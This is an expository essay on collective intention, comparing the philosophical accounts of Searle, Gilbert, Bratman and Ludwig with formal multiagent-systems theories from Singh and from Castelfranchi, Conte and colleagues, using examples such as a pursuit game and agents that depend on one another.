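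In *The New Leviathan* (1942), R. G. Collingwood wrote that each participant in a joint enterprise needs a general idea of the whole, an idea of his own part, and knowledge that he has partners, though not of who they are. The inmates miss this standard only because their belief that they have partners is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Even if it uses we-intentions, then, an account of what a group intends must explain how the members' attitudes are connected. *Shared Agency* notes that Searle doesn't explain this.

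Ludwig also doubts that we-intentions are a special kind of attitude. If you are pushing a car and a stranger comes to help, you form some new beliefs and accept the help. It is hard to believe that you also exchange one kind of intention for another. If there were two kinds, one would expect languages to have two verbs for them, as they do for believing and wanting. He thinks the difference lies in what people intend, and he begins from an ambiguity in sentences about what "we" did. "We sang the anthem" can mean either of two things:

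- For each of us, there is a singing of the anthem of which that person is the only agent.
- There is a singing of the anthem of which each of us is an agent, and nobody else is.

The two readings differ mainly in the order of "each" and "there is", like the two readings of "everyone loves someone". On the second reading, we sang together, but the only agents are individual people. If Ludwig is right, sentences with a plural subject give no reason to believe in a group agent.

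### Gilbert's plural subject

Ludwig lists Gilbert among the philosophers who accept group agents. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she holds that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". Roughly, they must together behave as a single person with that intention would. People with such a commitment form what she calls a plural subject. The commitment arises when each person openly expresses readiness for it, and it isn't a sum of personal commitments that each could cancel alone.

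She argues that any account of shared intention must meet three criteria. It must imply that the participants owe one another actions that fit the intention, and that none of them can remove its constraints without the others' agreement. It must also allow them to share an intention even if none of them personally intends to act on it.

Suppose two hikers agree to climb a hill. Halfway up, each concludes that he is too tired to reach the top but doesn't tell the other. In the theory of Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, the joint goal ends when the first hiker gives up, though he should tell the other. On Gilbert's view, the hikers still share the intention to reach the top because neither has released the other.

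The third criterion matters most for the question of reduction because it would allow a group to intend something that no member intends. It is also the most disputed. Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, say it has "debatable merit" and leave it out of their model. The second criterion also has critics, because it seems harsh to require the other walker's consent before someone may withdraw from a walk.

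On Gilbert's view, joint commitment depends on what people have done as well as on their present states of mind. A second pair of hikers could have the same goals and beliefs as the first pair, including a vivid memory of agreeing to climb the hill, even though they never spoke. Only the first pair seems to have a joint commitment. If so, what a plural subject intends does not supervene on its members' present minds, although it may still supervene on their minds and past actions together.

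### What the first class lacks

In 1990 the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs published *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Intentionality*, a reply that restated Searle's position in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. According to the summary by Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg, Hobbs agreed that joint intentions don't reduce in the way that Tuomela and Miller, and Grosz and Sidner, had proposed. He argued for a notion of a collective agent, whose joint intentions are tied to joint goals and to suitable mutual beliefs. His account also relies on commitment, which creates mutual belief in a collective plan, and responsibility, which holds each agent to his part of it. In these terms, the second class has one plan with a part for every graduate, while the first class has many separate plans with the same hoped-for result. Programs can represent goals and plans, so Hobbs's version is more useful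 to an engineer than a primitive attitude would be.

Rao and colleagues used a similar idea to defend their own logic, in which a group can jointly intend something only if it is also a joint goal of the group. They replied that the first class has no joint goal of serving humanity, and therefore no joint intention. The second class could have acquired a joint goal by meeting on graduation day and adopting one.

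Whether this reply works depends on what the goal is. If each graduate wants only to help humanity himself, their goals differ and there is no joint goal. But presumably they also all want humanity to be better off, and mutually believe that they do. That makes it a joint goal on the most inclusive reading of the definition in *Social Plans*, just as rain was for the people in the drought. The goal can even be that all the graduates pursue their own interests and humanity is better off as a result. The second class agreed on exactly this, and a graduate in the first class who believes Adam Smith has good reason to want it too.

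Rao and colleagues could say that the first class doesn't jointly *intend* this, because a graduate may want the others to pursue their interests without intending that they do. But that reply gives up the claim that the first class has no joint goal. Their weaker rule for adopting joint goals adds to the difficulty, because two graduates of the first class could verify each other's goals in casual conversation.

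The reply therefore needs a non-circular account of what the pact adds, and Grosz and Hunsberger come close to providing one. In their model, each member has an ordinary intention that the group do something, and a rule allows members to update that intention only in accordance with the group's decisions. If two people are planning to make dinner together, one can't settle on Martha's house while the other settles on Larry's.

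On this account, designers must specify how a group reaches a decision, so that the phrase "decision of the group" does not presuppose another joint intention. They must state what inputs an agent can make, when it may make them, which combinations of inputs establish a decision, and how all the members learn of it. A vote with an announced result would qualify. None of this requires the members to have a joint goal already.

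Grosz and Hunsberger say that their model distinguishes the two classes because only the second has intentions of the form "that we help humanity by each pursuing our own selfish interests". But a graduate in the first class might have a very similar intention, so the classes seem to differ mainly in the rule about changing it. The banker in the first class can leave for the charity as soon as he changes his mind, whereas in the second class he has to raise the change with the others first. This account needs no new kind of intention and also satisfies Gilbert's first two criteria, but it explains joint activity using obligations and a decision procedure as well as the members' mental states.

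### Bratman's reductive answer

Michael Bratman thinks ordinary intentions are enough if they have the right content. His theory covers small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else. As examples, Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, gives two people singing a duet, but not an orchestra with a conductor, and two people walking together, but not a school trip led by a teacher. Suppose Ana and Ben share an intention to paint a house. On Bratman's account:

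1. Each intends that they paint the house.
2. Their intentions interlock: each intends that they paint it by way of the other's intention as well as his or her own.
3. Each intends that their subplans mesh, meaning that it is possible to carry out both of their more detailed plans.
4. Each intends that they respond to each other's plans and actions along the way.
5. Each believes that if they both keep these intentions, they will paint the house because of them.
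6. All of this is common knowledge between them.

The painting itself is a shared activity only if these intentions lead to it through what *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's theory, describes as public mutual responsiveness.

The second condition rules out a case that Bratman describes in his lecture slides. A gangster may intend that "we" go to San Francisco by throwing you into the trunk of his car. He intends that you both go, but he doesn't intend this to happen through your intention to go. The third condition applies if Ana plans to paint the whole house green and Ben plans to paint all of it purple. They don't need to have settled on a color yet, but each must intend that their plans end up compatible. Their reasons may differ, as when politicians from rival parties pass a law together, each for reasons the other rejects.

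The first class of graduates does not meet these conditions. If two of them are after the same client, neither intends to adjust his plan to the other's, and nothing in the invisible hand theory suggests he should. If Searle gave the graduates the missing intentions, each would intend that they help humanity by way of one another's intentions, with compatible plans and a readiness to adjust. That sounds so much like cooperation that the example would no longer be a counterexample. Searle's argument is therefore a serious problem for Tuomela and Miller's theory but not for Bratman's.

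The theory faces its own circularity objection, because the phrase "that they paint the house" appears inside the intentions that are supposed to explain their painting it together. Bratman replies that in the basic case the phrase needs only a weak concept of what they do, one that doesn't imply a shared intention. If Ana paints the front of a house and Ben paints the back, each unaware of the other, in a weak sense they have painted the house. Ludwig's second reading supports this reply, since one event can have several agents who don't intend it jointly. The reply is less convincing for an activity that has no weak version. Two people can't make a pact by accident, so it is hard to describe their intention to make one without using the idea of doing it together.

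Another objection is that Ben can't intend what Ana will do, because it isn't up to him. Bratman speaks of intending *that* they paint rather than intending *to* paint, which allows someone else to do part of the work. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work on we-intentions preceded Searle's, had already rejected this approach. He argued that to intend that something happen is to intend to make it happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, he concluded that such an intention treats other people as things to influence and doesn't involve sharing anything with them.

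The interlocking condition answers part of this, because Ben intends the painting to come about through Ana's own intention. If he is consistent, his intention will also lead him to reject options that would prevent the two of them from painting, and it will normally dispose him to help Ana with her side of the house. Abraham Roth accepts that people who act together must treat each other's plans as constraints on their own, but doubts that this requirement comes from an individual intention to do so.

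The disagreement remains open. *Collective Intentionality* (revised December 2020) reports that a growing number of philosophers think individual intentions and common knowledge don't add up to a collective intention. Most also accept that every attitude involved belongs to some individual, and they try to state the two claims so that they are compatible. Bratman holds in his lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that our capacity to plan our own activities over time, together with certain further elements, is enough for acting together.

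Butterfill's *Planning for Collective Agency* (2016) contrasts parallel planning with Bratman's interconnected planning, in which people's plans are partly about one another's plans. In parallel planning, each person individually plans everyone's actions. Two robots carrying a ladder could coordinate this way. If each works out the best moves for both and they get the same answer, each can do its own part without any intention about the other's intentions.

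### Groups without a shared intention

Group goals could reduce to members' mental states even if Searle is right that joint intentions do not. The first class of graduates has no joint intention, but each member wants humanity to be better off. On the uniform reading, this is a goal of the class, and it reduces entirely to what the graduates want, so it can be explained without a we-intention or a pact.

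The harder cases are those in which members don't want what the group is said to want. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Shared Agency*, the United States increases funding for physics in order to win the space race. A graduate student takes the money, does research on rockets and teaches undergraduates. He wants a career and a mortgage he can afford, and doesn't care about the space race. The entry uses him to argue that someone can belong to a larger agent without being committed to its aims, so positing such agents may not help to explain how people act together. He is also a problem for anyone who hopes to explain every group goal by joint intentions. His work contributes to winning the space race, and not by accident, yet he has no we-intention to win it, has made no joint commitment to win it, and has no plans for winning it that interlock with anybody else's.

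A group doesn't want everything its members bring about. *Shared Agency* also describes people who cause severe environmental damage as a side effect of their separate projects. None of them intends the damage, and nobody would say that the polluters as a group want it. The student doesn't intend the result of his work either. The difference seems to be that somebody funded his research to get that result, whereas nobody set up the polluters' projects to damage the environment.

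## Group intentions read from strategies and organisation (1990)

In *Group Intentions*, Singh concluded that a theory of what a group intends should begin with what each member is set to do and how the members' actions fit together, rather than with what the members believe about one another. He started from groups such as corporations and ant colonies. Most employees of a large corporation don't know who most of their colleagues are, yet all contribute to what it does, and an ant may not be aware of belonging to a group at all.

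In Singh's view, a group can intend something that some of its members oppose. The U.S. Senate, for example, intends a law if more than half of the senators do. An army may include drafted pacifists and enemy spies, but he says their presence perhaps doesn't affect the army's intentions much, although it may greatly reduce the army's chances of success.

### Objections to mutual belief

Singh criticised the theories of Grosz and Sidner and of Cohen and Levesque, which both require mutual belief. Mutual belief is hard to establish when messages are unreliable, and agents need a lot of computing power to hold beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Singh suspected that the requirement made sense mainly for conversation, where people's actions mainly affect one another's minds. When a crew builds a house, the physical effects matter most.

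He also proposed a test. If a group has exactly one member, the group should intend what that member intends. Theories that use mutual belief seem to fail this test. For a group whose only member is x, the definition of a joint goal in *Social Plans*, which appeared a year later, becomes:

JGOAL({x}, p) = GOAL(x, p) ∧ BEL(x, GOAL(x, p)) ∧ BEL(x, BEL(x, GOAL(x, p))) ∧ …

So x must want p, believe that it wants p, believe that it believes this, and so on. Singh regarded this "introspective" intention as a different concept from intention. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for dirt may want the carpet clean, but if it stores no information about its own goals, it does not have that goal as a group of one.

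If an agent always knows what it wants and believes, the extra conditions are true whenever the first one is, so a group of one wants exactly what its member wants. But the objection holds for agents that can't reason explicitly, and Singh wanted his theory to cover them too.

Singh also objected that mutual belief is the same for everyone who has it, so theories based on it must treat all members alike. This is too strong, since the two children building a tower of blocks can share a mutual belief that gives them different jobs. But he is right that a list of members and their beliefs can leave out how a group is organized. In his example, the UN Security Council intends to censure a country only if a majority of its members do and none of the five permanent members objects. A council with the same members and opinions but no veto could intend to censure a country even when the actual council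 does not.

### Strategies and interactions

In Singh's theory, a strategy is an abstract description of how an agent behaves. The basic strategies are do(A), which means bringing about the condition A, and wait(A), waiting until A is true. One can put strategies in sequence, make them conditional, or repeat them while a condition lasts. An agent carries out do(A) if it achieves A without breaking background constraints, such as not running into a car. It may do more than A requires. The strategy needn't be a plan or program stored in the agent, and may simply result from how the agent was built.

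A group consists of its members and restrictions on how they interact. Some restrictions concern strategic interactions, which include commands, assertions and cases in which one member relies on a condition that another brings about. In American football, for example, the receivers run the patterns the quarterback asks for. Other restrictions concern reactive interactions, which are roughly the group's habits. For example, a player whose strategy is to run forward may still block an opponent who is about to tackle a teammate.

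A group's strategy contains one strategy for each member. The group performs it when every member carries out its own part and the interactions satisfy all the restrictions. Singh's core definition is then:

G intends p if and only if there is a strategy Y such that G has Y and Y leads to p.

A group has Y when each member has its part of Y. If a member is itself a group, each of its own members must have a part, and so on down to individuals. Y leads to p when p comes true at some point in every possible future in which the group performs Y. This definition considers only futures in which the group performs Y successfully, so a group can intend something that it will fail to bring about.

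The example of the loader and the driver shows what the restrictions add. The van's rear door is open. The loader's strategy is to put the parcel in the van and then shut the door, and the driver's is to drive the van to the customer. If the driver may leave at any time, the van could reach the customer empty and be loaded after it returns. Both robots would then have carried out their strategies without a delivery, so the pair doesn't intend to deliver the parcel. If the van can't start until the loader has shut the door, every successful performance includes a delivery, and the pair intends one. Neither robot intends it alone, because the loader's strategy doesn't guarantee that anyone will drive the van, and the driver could carry out its own strategy with no parcel on board.

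On the pooled reading, the pair has the same goal with or without the lock on the van. Under Singh's definition, the two cases differ because how the members' actions fit together is part of what makes them this particular group.

Singh counts only necessary consequences as intended. Someone who loads paper into a printer has to pull out the tray, so an observer may say that he intends to. He also picks up a particular ream of paper, but he doesn't intend to pick up that one, since another would have done as well. Habits can make a consequence necessary. If two agents load the printer together, and one always fetches the paper after the other has pulled out the tray, the pair intends these actions in this order. A pair with the same strategies but without the habit does not.

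### The pursuit game

Singh applied the definition to a standard problem in distributed AI. Four agents called Blue chase an agent called Red on a finite grid. In each cycle, an agent may stay where it is or move one square up, down, left or right. The Blues win if they occupy the four squares next to Red, and they lose if Red gets to the edge of the grid. Blue 1 is to take the square above Red, Blue 2 the square to its right, Blue 3 the square below it and Blue 4 the square to its left.

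Blue 1 applies the first of these rules that fits its position:

1. If it is more than one row above Red, it moves down.
2. If it is to the left of Red, it moves right.
3. If it is to the right of Red, it moves left.
4. If it is below Red, it moves up.
5. Otherwise it stays where it is.

Suppose Red stays at column 5, row 5, written (5,5), and Blue 1 starts at (3,9). Blue 1 is four rows above Red, so it moves down to (3,8), (3,7) and (3,6). It is then only one row above Red, so the first rule no longer applies. Since it is still to the left of Red, it moves right to (4,6) and (5,6). It reaches this square above Red in five moves and stays there. After two cycles in position, its strategy is complete. The other Blues follow similar rules to reach (6,5), (5,4) and (4,5).

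None of the four Blues intends to win. Blue 1's strategy guarantees only that it will stand at (5,6), and Red can still escape in three directions. But if all four carry out their strategies, they surround Red, so the group intends to win. No Blue has to know what the group intends, or even that there is a group. Singh reaches the same conclusion for a version in which Blue 1 commands the others.

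Here the group's goal comes from four separate strategies, without any shared intention. However, the rules don't work from every starting position. If Blue 1 starts at (3,5), in the same row as Red, the second rule sends it right to (4,5) and then into Red's square. Singh assumes that lower layers of the design prevent collisions, but these layers would also have to steer Blue 1 around Red. Blue 1's intention to stand above Red therefore depends partly on mechanisms outside the five rules.

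The other qualification concerns timing. Suppose Red pauses for two cycles with Blue 1 in position, then moves on while the other Blues are still approaching. Blue 1 has completed its strategy and doesn't follow. Each of the others may later reach its own side of Red, but the four are never in place together. Singh's general result about combinations allows for this, because if one member intends p and another intends q, the group intends that both come true, together or one after the other. A win requires all four Blues to be in place at once, so the group intends to win if Red is sure to stand still, or if the Blues' strategies keep them following Red until all four are in position.

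What a group intends also depends on how much detail one uses to describe its members. Singh first gives Blue 1 the simple strategy of getting above Red, and then the detailed rules. The detailed rules, unlike the simple strategy, support the claim that a Blue 1 far above Red also intends to move down before it moves sideways, as long as Red doesn't move up.

Singh places no restrictions on how the Blues interact, except in the version with a commander. But if a group needs no such restrictions, a loader in Hamburg and a robot vacuum cleaner in Lima also form a group, which intends that the parcel be loaded and the carpet be clean. The theory defines what a given group intends, but not which collections of agents count as groups.

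### Valid and invalid consequences

Besides the result about combinations, three principles follow from the core definition:

- A group with one member and no restrictions intends exactly what its member intends.
- If every member intends p, the group intends p.
- If any member intends p, the group intends p.

Two others do not follow:

- If the group intends p, at least one member intends p.
- If the group intends p, the members mutually believe that they all intend p.

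The definition satisfies the first principle, the one-member test. The pursuit game is a counterexample to the two principles that don't follow from the definition.

The principle about any member is hard to accept. Suppose the soldiers in an army have strategies for taking a hill, and a spy among them has the strategy of burning the army's fuel depot. The army's strategy consists of all its members' strategies, including the spy's, so the depot burns whenever the army performs its strategy successfully. By the core definition, the army therefore intends to burn its own depot. This contradicts Singh's remark that spies may not affect an army's intentions much.

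Adding a restriction that forbids the sabotage makes the result worse, because no performance can both obey the restriction and include the spy's part. The army then has no successful way to perform its strategy, so it intends everything, including its own defeat, as with conflicting goals on the pooled reading. The same happens without a restriction if the soldiers' strategy is to keep a bridge standing until Sunday and the spy's is to blow it up on Friday. Singh notes that a combined intention may hold "vacuously" because the group can't perform the strategy, but his definition doesn't rule such cases out.

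The core definition gives no way to separate what the spy does in his role as a soldier from the rest of his behavior, although it would be natural to count only the former.

### What a strategy is for

Singh introduced a second definition to deal with a related problem. Under the core definition, a group that intends p also intends everything that p entails. He thinks this is acceptable for an observer who ignores the agents' mental states, but not in general, because people often don't intend the consequences of what they intend. For example, if the polluters' separate projects unavoidably cause environmental damage, the core definition implies that they intend the damage as a group.

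On the second definition, a group intends p only if it has a strategy that leads to p and the strategy is also *for* p. For individuals, the model simply records what each strategy is for. Singh offers three ways to extend this to groups:

- At least one member's part is for p.
- Every member's part is for p.
- The members mutually believe that every member's part is for p.

The choice affects which principles hold:

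| Principle | Core definition | One member's purpose | Every member's purpose | Mutual belief about purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If any member intends p, the group does | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| If every member intends p, the group does | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| If the group intends p, the members mutually believe that they all do | No | No | No | Yes |

All three versions imply that the polluters don't intend the damage, provided that none of them is out to cause it. The spy is a harder case. If one member's purpose is enough, the army still intends to burn its own depot, because that is the purpose of the spy's strategy. If every member must share the purpose, the army doesn't intend the sabotage, because the ordinary soldiers' strategies aren't for that. But then the army doesn't intend to take the hill either, because the spy's strategy isn't for taking it. A single drafted pacifist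 would also prevent the army from intending to take the hill. The spy can therefore add to the army's intentions under the first requirement and block them under the second, while Singh's remark suggests that he should be able to do neither.

The third version also blocks the sabotage, but only by bringing back mutual belief. Singh points out that if the members must also mutually believe that each has its part of the strategy, the theory becomes very close to Grosz and Sidner's.

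None of these versions preserves the result of the pursuit game. Each Blue's strategy is for reaching a particular square, not for winning, so the group doesn't intend to win even on the weakest version. Singh notes the general point that a group may fail to intend a combination of its members' intentions because no member's strategy is for the combination. Requiring purposes therefore stops the theory from counting members' sabotage and side effects as things the group intends, but it also means that a group can intend only what at least one member has as a purpose, which removes the theory's most interesting feature.

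### Whether agents can use the theory

In the workshop volume of Steiner and Müller (1991), Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg complained that Singh ascribes intentions by observing how agents interact, and that his formalism doesn't allow explicit reasoning about other agents' attitudes. This matters if the agents have to adapt. Suppose Red is about to get away on the left and Blue 1 is close enough to block it. Blue 1 should abandon the square above Red for now, but it has no reason to do so unless it knows that the group is trying to surround Red. It would also help Blue 1 to know whether Blue 4 will cover the left side.

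Singh had discussed a similar case himself. He agreed that a group whose members are aware of it is generally more robust, and that a Blue might put off its own goal to keep Red from escaping. To describe such groups, he strengthened what it takes for a group to have a strategy. He gave four possible additions:

1. Each member believes that the restrictions on its own interactions hold.
2. Each member believes that all the group's restrictions hold.
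3. Each member believes that the others have their parts of the strategy.
4. The members mutually believe that each has its part.

So the complaint is fair to the core definition but too strong for the whole theory, which allows beliefs about other agents' strategies. But Singh left most of the account of belief to other researchers. He also claims that his theory passes the one-member test only with the first two additions. With the other two, a sole member would have to believe that it has its own strategy, which is the kind of introspection he objected to in other theories.

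The disagreement is partly about who will use the theory. In its basic form, Singh meant it for reasoning about agents from the outside, as a biologist might describe an ant colony. Rao and his colleagues were designing agents that would themselves form plans with others. Singh, Rao and Georgeff later presented both approaches in their chapter *Formal Methods in DAI*, which offers Singh's account as an alternative to mutual belief. In his account, a group's structure rules out certain futures, such as those in which members disobey their leader or break their promises. Because fewer futures remain, more is true in all of them, and the group intends more than its members would if considered separately.

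### A reduction, but not to minds

Singh said he was not trying to reduce social structure to psychological concepts. His theory is still a reduction in the broad sense, because it defines a group's intentions by facts about its members and how they interact. The core definition refers to the members' strategies, the restrictions on their interactions and what would happen if they succeeded. None of these is an attitude of the group, so the definition isn't circular. It also doesn't require members to share an intention or even know about each other.

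A group's intentions don't supervene on its members' mental states. The loader and the driver can have the same beliefs and strategies whether or not the van has a lock, but they intend a delivery only if it does. The group's intentions don't supervene on those states and the group's organization together either, because they also depend on the surroundings. When two agents set out to fill a printer, whether they intend to pull out a tray depends on whether the printer has one.

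On the core definition, the same is true of a single agent. It intends to pull out the tray if it can't load the paper otherwise, even if it hasn't yet discovered that there is a tray. Searle, by contrast, required that what a person intends not depend on whether he is right about his surroundings. Someone who accepts this constraint will say that Singh has defined what agents are set to bring about, which isn't quite what they intend. This seems right for people, but it is less clear that ants and simple robots have intentions beyond what they are set to bring about.

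The theory explains how the Blues win but not why their strategies fit together. The rules allow all four Blues to occupy the same square, so they could all have had the strategy of standing above Red. Each would then have succeeded in its own strategy, but Red would still have had three ways out. The actual strategies fit together because Singh specified at the start that the Blues should take different sides, which is a fact about the person who set up the game rather than about the Blues.

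### Teams held together by commitments

Singh later defined more of a group's structure by what its members owe one another. *The Intentions of Teams* (Singh, 1998) describes a team as consisting of its members, their social commitments and the ways in which they have to coordinate their actions. In a social commitment, a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring something about, in a context that is usually the team. For example, a goalkeeper is committed to his teammates and the team to block shots. Not all coordination involves a commitment. A soccer player may rush to help a teammate surrounded by opponents just because he wants to.

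The new theory distinguishes a team's intentions as outsiders see them from its intentions as its members see them. Singh's examples are "North Korea intends to invade South Korea" and "The North Koreans intend to invade South Korea." A team intends p in the outward sense if p is true in every future that fits its members' intentions, their commitments and the required coordination. In the inward sense, the members must also have a commitment to the team to bring p about. A still stronger sense, which Singh calls joint, also requires them to be committed to each other. None of these senses requires mutual belief.

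Suppose Al intends to hang a picture and Bo intends to hang a mirror. As a team, they outwardly intend to hang both. They may not inwardly intend this, because neither may be committed to hanging both. In the outward sense, a team still intends whatever any of its members intends. Singh's example is an army brigade, which intends to control a bridge if one of its platoons intends to. This seems right for the platoon, but the principle also applies to the spy, so the army still outwardly intends to burn its own depot.

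The principle fails for the inward sense, where commitments are more useful than purposes. The other soldiers have no commitment to the army to burn the depot, so the army doesn't inwardly intend to burn it. The spy may have sworn an oath that commits him to helping the army win, even though he is working against it. A definition based only on members' commitments would therefore not give him a veto.

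This depends on commitments being different from intentions. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder, but it can't have the goal of getting all of them on board. Commitments also don't depend on what the parties believe. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, Alessia can hold her to the offer even if she suspects Bianca never meant to supply it. The members of a team don't need to know who the other members are, because their commitments to the team are enough to connect them.

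Singh's later work kept some role for mutual belief. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh 1999) treats the earlier strategic interactions as relying on explicit commitments, which at least one agent represents, and the earlier habits as implicit commitments, such as the commitment not to cut into the line at a bus stop. Singh describes implicit commitments as things the agents implicitly know in common without having to say them. This is consistent with his objection to mutual belief, because he doubted that agents could create it by exchanging messages over unreliable channels but did not doubt that they could have it from the start.

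A team's intentions now depend partly on commitments, which Singh holds don't reduce to anyone's mental states. The definition also refers to the team itself, whereas the 1990 definition referred only to individuals and their dealings with one another. In the inward sense, what a team intends depends on what its members owe the team, so the team must exist as something they can owe things to. The definition isn't circular, because owing something to a team doesn't presuppose that the team intends anything. Singh treats groups as named agents that can keep their identity as members come and go.

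## Objective dependence between agents (1990–1995)

Singh's Blues surround Red because a designer gave them strategies that fit together. Researchers in Rome asked why agents without such a designer would interact, and answered that agents need each other. In the workshop volume edited by Steiner and Müller (1991), Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta called dependence the basis of social interaction and began to formalize it. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) claimed in *Foundations for interaction* that any model of social behavior presupposes a theory of how agents depend on one another.

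The Rome researchers also had a practical reason. The channels between programs have limited capacity, so agents can't ask everyone for everything. People who need help usually think about who could help and why that person might agree, rather than putting a request in a mailbox and waiting for somebody to answer. The researchers wanted programs to do the same.

### Who needs whom

The simplest kind of dependence isn't social. Someone who wants to drive a nail into a wall depends on a hammer. In social dependence, another agent's action takes the place of the hammer. Agent x depends on agent y for action a and goal p when:

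1. x has p as a goal;
2. x can't do a;
3. y can do a;
4. if y does a, p will eventually come true.

Suppose Carla wants her wall painted but can't paint, and Dario is a painter. Carla depends on Dario even if neither has heard of the other, because the definition of dependence doesn't mention what anyone believes. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta stressed this because they thought most work in distributed AI took social relations to be fundamentally mental. The definition does require a goal, however. If Carla likes her wall as it is, she doesn't depend on Dario, though he could create the dependence by convincing her that the wall looks shabby. Dependence is therefore objective in the sense that nobody has to know about it, but it still varies with what people want.

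The second clause requires only that x can't do a, so x might still be able to reach p in some other way. Carla might be unable to use a brush but able to use a spray gun. When the Rome researchers describe the condition in words, they say x is unable to realize p, which is stronger. Their formula is deliberately looser, because agents often have several ways to get what they want and must choose between doing something themselves and asking another agent. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (2019) distinguishes strong dependence, in which A needs B, from weak dependence, in which A is merely better off relying on B.

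The "if" in the fourth clause must mean that y's act *would* lead to p. In elementary logic, "if y does a, then p" is true whenever y doesn't do a. On that reading, if a dentist can pull teeth but never does, and Carla can't pull teeth, then she depends on him to get her wall painted.

### Patterns of dependence

An agent may depend on several others at once. In "or" dependence, the agent needs only one of them, either because they can all perform the same action or because each can perform a different action that leads to the goal. Carla depends on the painters in her town in this way if any of them could paint her wall. In "and" dependence, the agent needs more than one action. Carla may need a plasterer and a painter for the same wall, or one neighbor for two unrelated tasks, such as feeding her cat and fixing her bicycle.

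Two agents can also depend on each other. Their dependence is mutual when they need each other's actions to reach the same goal, and reciprocal when they need each other's actions for different goals. Two people who want to get the same piano upstairs may be mutually dependent. Carla and Dario are reciprocally dependent if he needs her money for his rent. The Rome researchers connect mutual dependence with cooperation and reciprocal dependence with exchange, and they hold that cooperation requires mutual dependence.

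One dependence can produce another. If Carla needs a ladder that her neighbor controls, she depends on the neighbor to give permission, stop using it or bring it over. If she needs Dario's help and Dario does whatever his brother asks, she also depends on the brother. Goal adoption, which means taking on a goal because another agent has it, produces dependence in a third way that matters more for groups. Suppose Carla needs Dario to carry her piano and Elena to drive the truck. If Dario learns of Carla's goal and is kind enough to adopt it, he also depends on Elena. If Elena adopts it too, all three share the goal, and she and Dario depend on each other.

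Almost any agent can do something that would help or harm another, so the number of dependences could grow without limit. The Rome researchers regarded this as an unsolved problem and suggested measuring how much one agent, x, depends on another, y. They proposed dividing the value of x's goal by the number of other agents x could turn to. Taken literally, this means dividing by zero when y is the only agent who can help, which is when x depends on y most. Counting y among the available agents would avoid the division by zero.

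### From needing someone to influencing them

An agent that learns of its dependence has a reason to do something about it. The 1991 paper derives this in four steps:

1. Carla believes that she depends on Dario to paint her wall.
2. So she believes that if Dario paints, she will have a painted wall.
3. An agent that wants p, and believes that q would lead to p, comes to want q. So Carla wants Dario to paint.
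4. Agents do only what they want to do. So Carla wants Dario to want to paint.

The paper calls the last line a goal of influencing. But the third step yields too many goals. If Carla believes that any of three painters would do, it follows that she wants all three to paint the same wall. The rule identifies possible means to an end, so the account also needs a way to choose between them.

Carla's dependence on Dario first gives him power over her. If he can convince her that he will paint if she pays, the rule in the third step gives her the goal of paying, as long as the painted wall is worth more to her than the money. Wanting to influence Dario doesn't give Carla the power to do so, but she can gain some by finding something he needs from her. She can try to persuade him to cooperate if he needs her help with the same goal, or offer an exchange if he needs it for a different one.

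Dario may then adopt the goal of a painted wall, but only for the money. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post about Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi's book *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), explains that one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that isn't in the other's interest. On the uniform reading, Carla and Dario now want a painted wall as a group, even though Dario will stop painting if the check bounces. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997), Castelfranchi distinguishes levels of goal adoption partly to explain what true collaboration is.

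### One act or two

The 1991 formula for mutual dependence applies the definition of social dependence twice, once in each direction. This doesn't work for cooperation. Suppose a gate opens only if one person holds up the latch while another pushes, and Ana can only push while Ben can only reach the latch. They need each other. But for Ana to depend on Ben, the fourth clause requires that if Ben lifts the latch, the gate will open, and it won't unless Ana pushes. The same problem arises in the other direction, so according to the formula, neither depends on the other.

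Suppose a gate has two locks, either of which opens it, and Ana has the key to one lock and Ben has the key to the other. Each can do something the other can't, which is to turn their own key, and that would open the gate. Under the formula, this makes them mutually dependent, although each could open the gate alone.

The Rome researchers evidently meant cases like the first gate, since they describe mutual dependence as involving a plan with at least two different acts. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992) use a definition that fits this case better in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*. Two agents, x and y, depend on each other for p when x can do one act, y can do another, and both will get p if both acts are done. Ana and Ben meet this condition at the gate with the latch.

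The later version still needs another clause, because the gate with two locks also opens if both people turn their keys, so the two acts together are enough there too. Castelfranchi and Conte say that the agents depend on each other with regard to the two acts, which suggests that each act is necessary, but their formula doesn't include this condition. For cooperation, the best definition seems to be that the two acts would bring about p together and that neither would do so alone. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020), whose examples include robots, avoids the difficulty differently. In its definition, one agent depends on another if the other can perform an action needed in a plan for the first agent's goal, so a single action doesn't have to achieve the goal by itself.

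### Two vandals in a gallery

Castelfranchi and Conte adapt an example from Richard Power to show how little cooperation may require. Two vandals arrive separately at an art gallery, each intending to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, and while he is busy with her, the other tears the picture. Neither vandal knows about the other, but each gets what she wants because of something the other does.

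This is accidental cooperation. Its definition, which comes from an earlier paper that Conte, Miceli and Castelfranchi wrote on the limits and levels of cooperation, has two parts:

- x and y are mutually dependent for p, with regard to one act by each of them;
- x does her act, and y does hers.

In the gallery example, one vandal distracts the guard and the other tears the picture. Castelfranchi and Conte don't consider this true cooperation, since neither vandal wants or expects her act to help the other. They include it because they think more developed forms of cooperation evolve from it.

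Now suppose that the vandals meet in a café beforehand and agree that one will start an argument with the guard while the other goes for the picture. This is full cooperation, which the same earlier paper defines as mutual knowledge between x and y that:

- they are mutually dependent for p, with regard to one act by each of them;
- they have the common goal that both acts be done.

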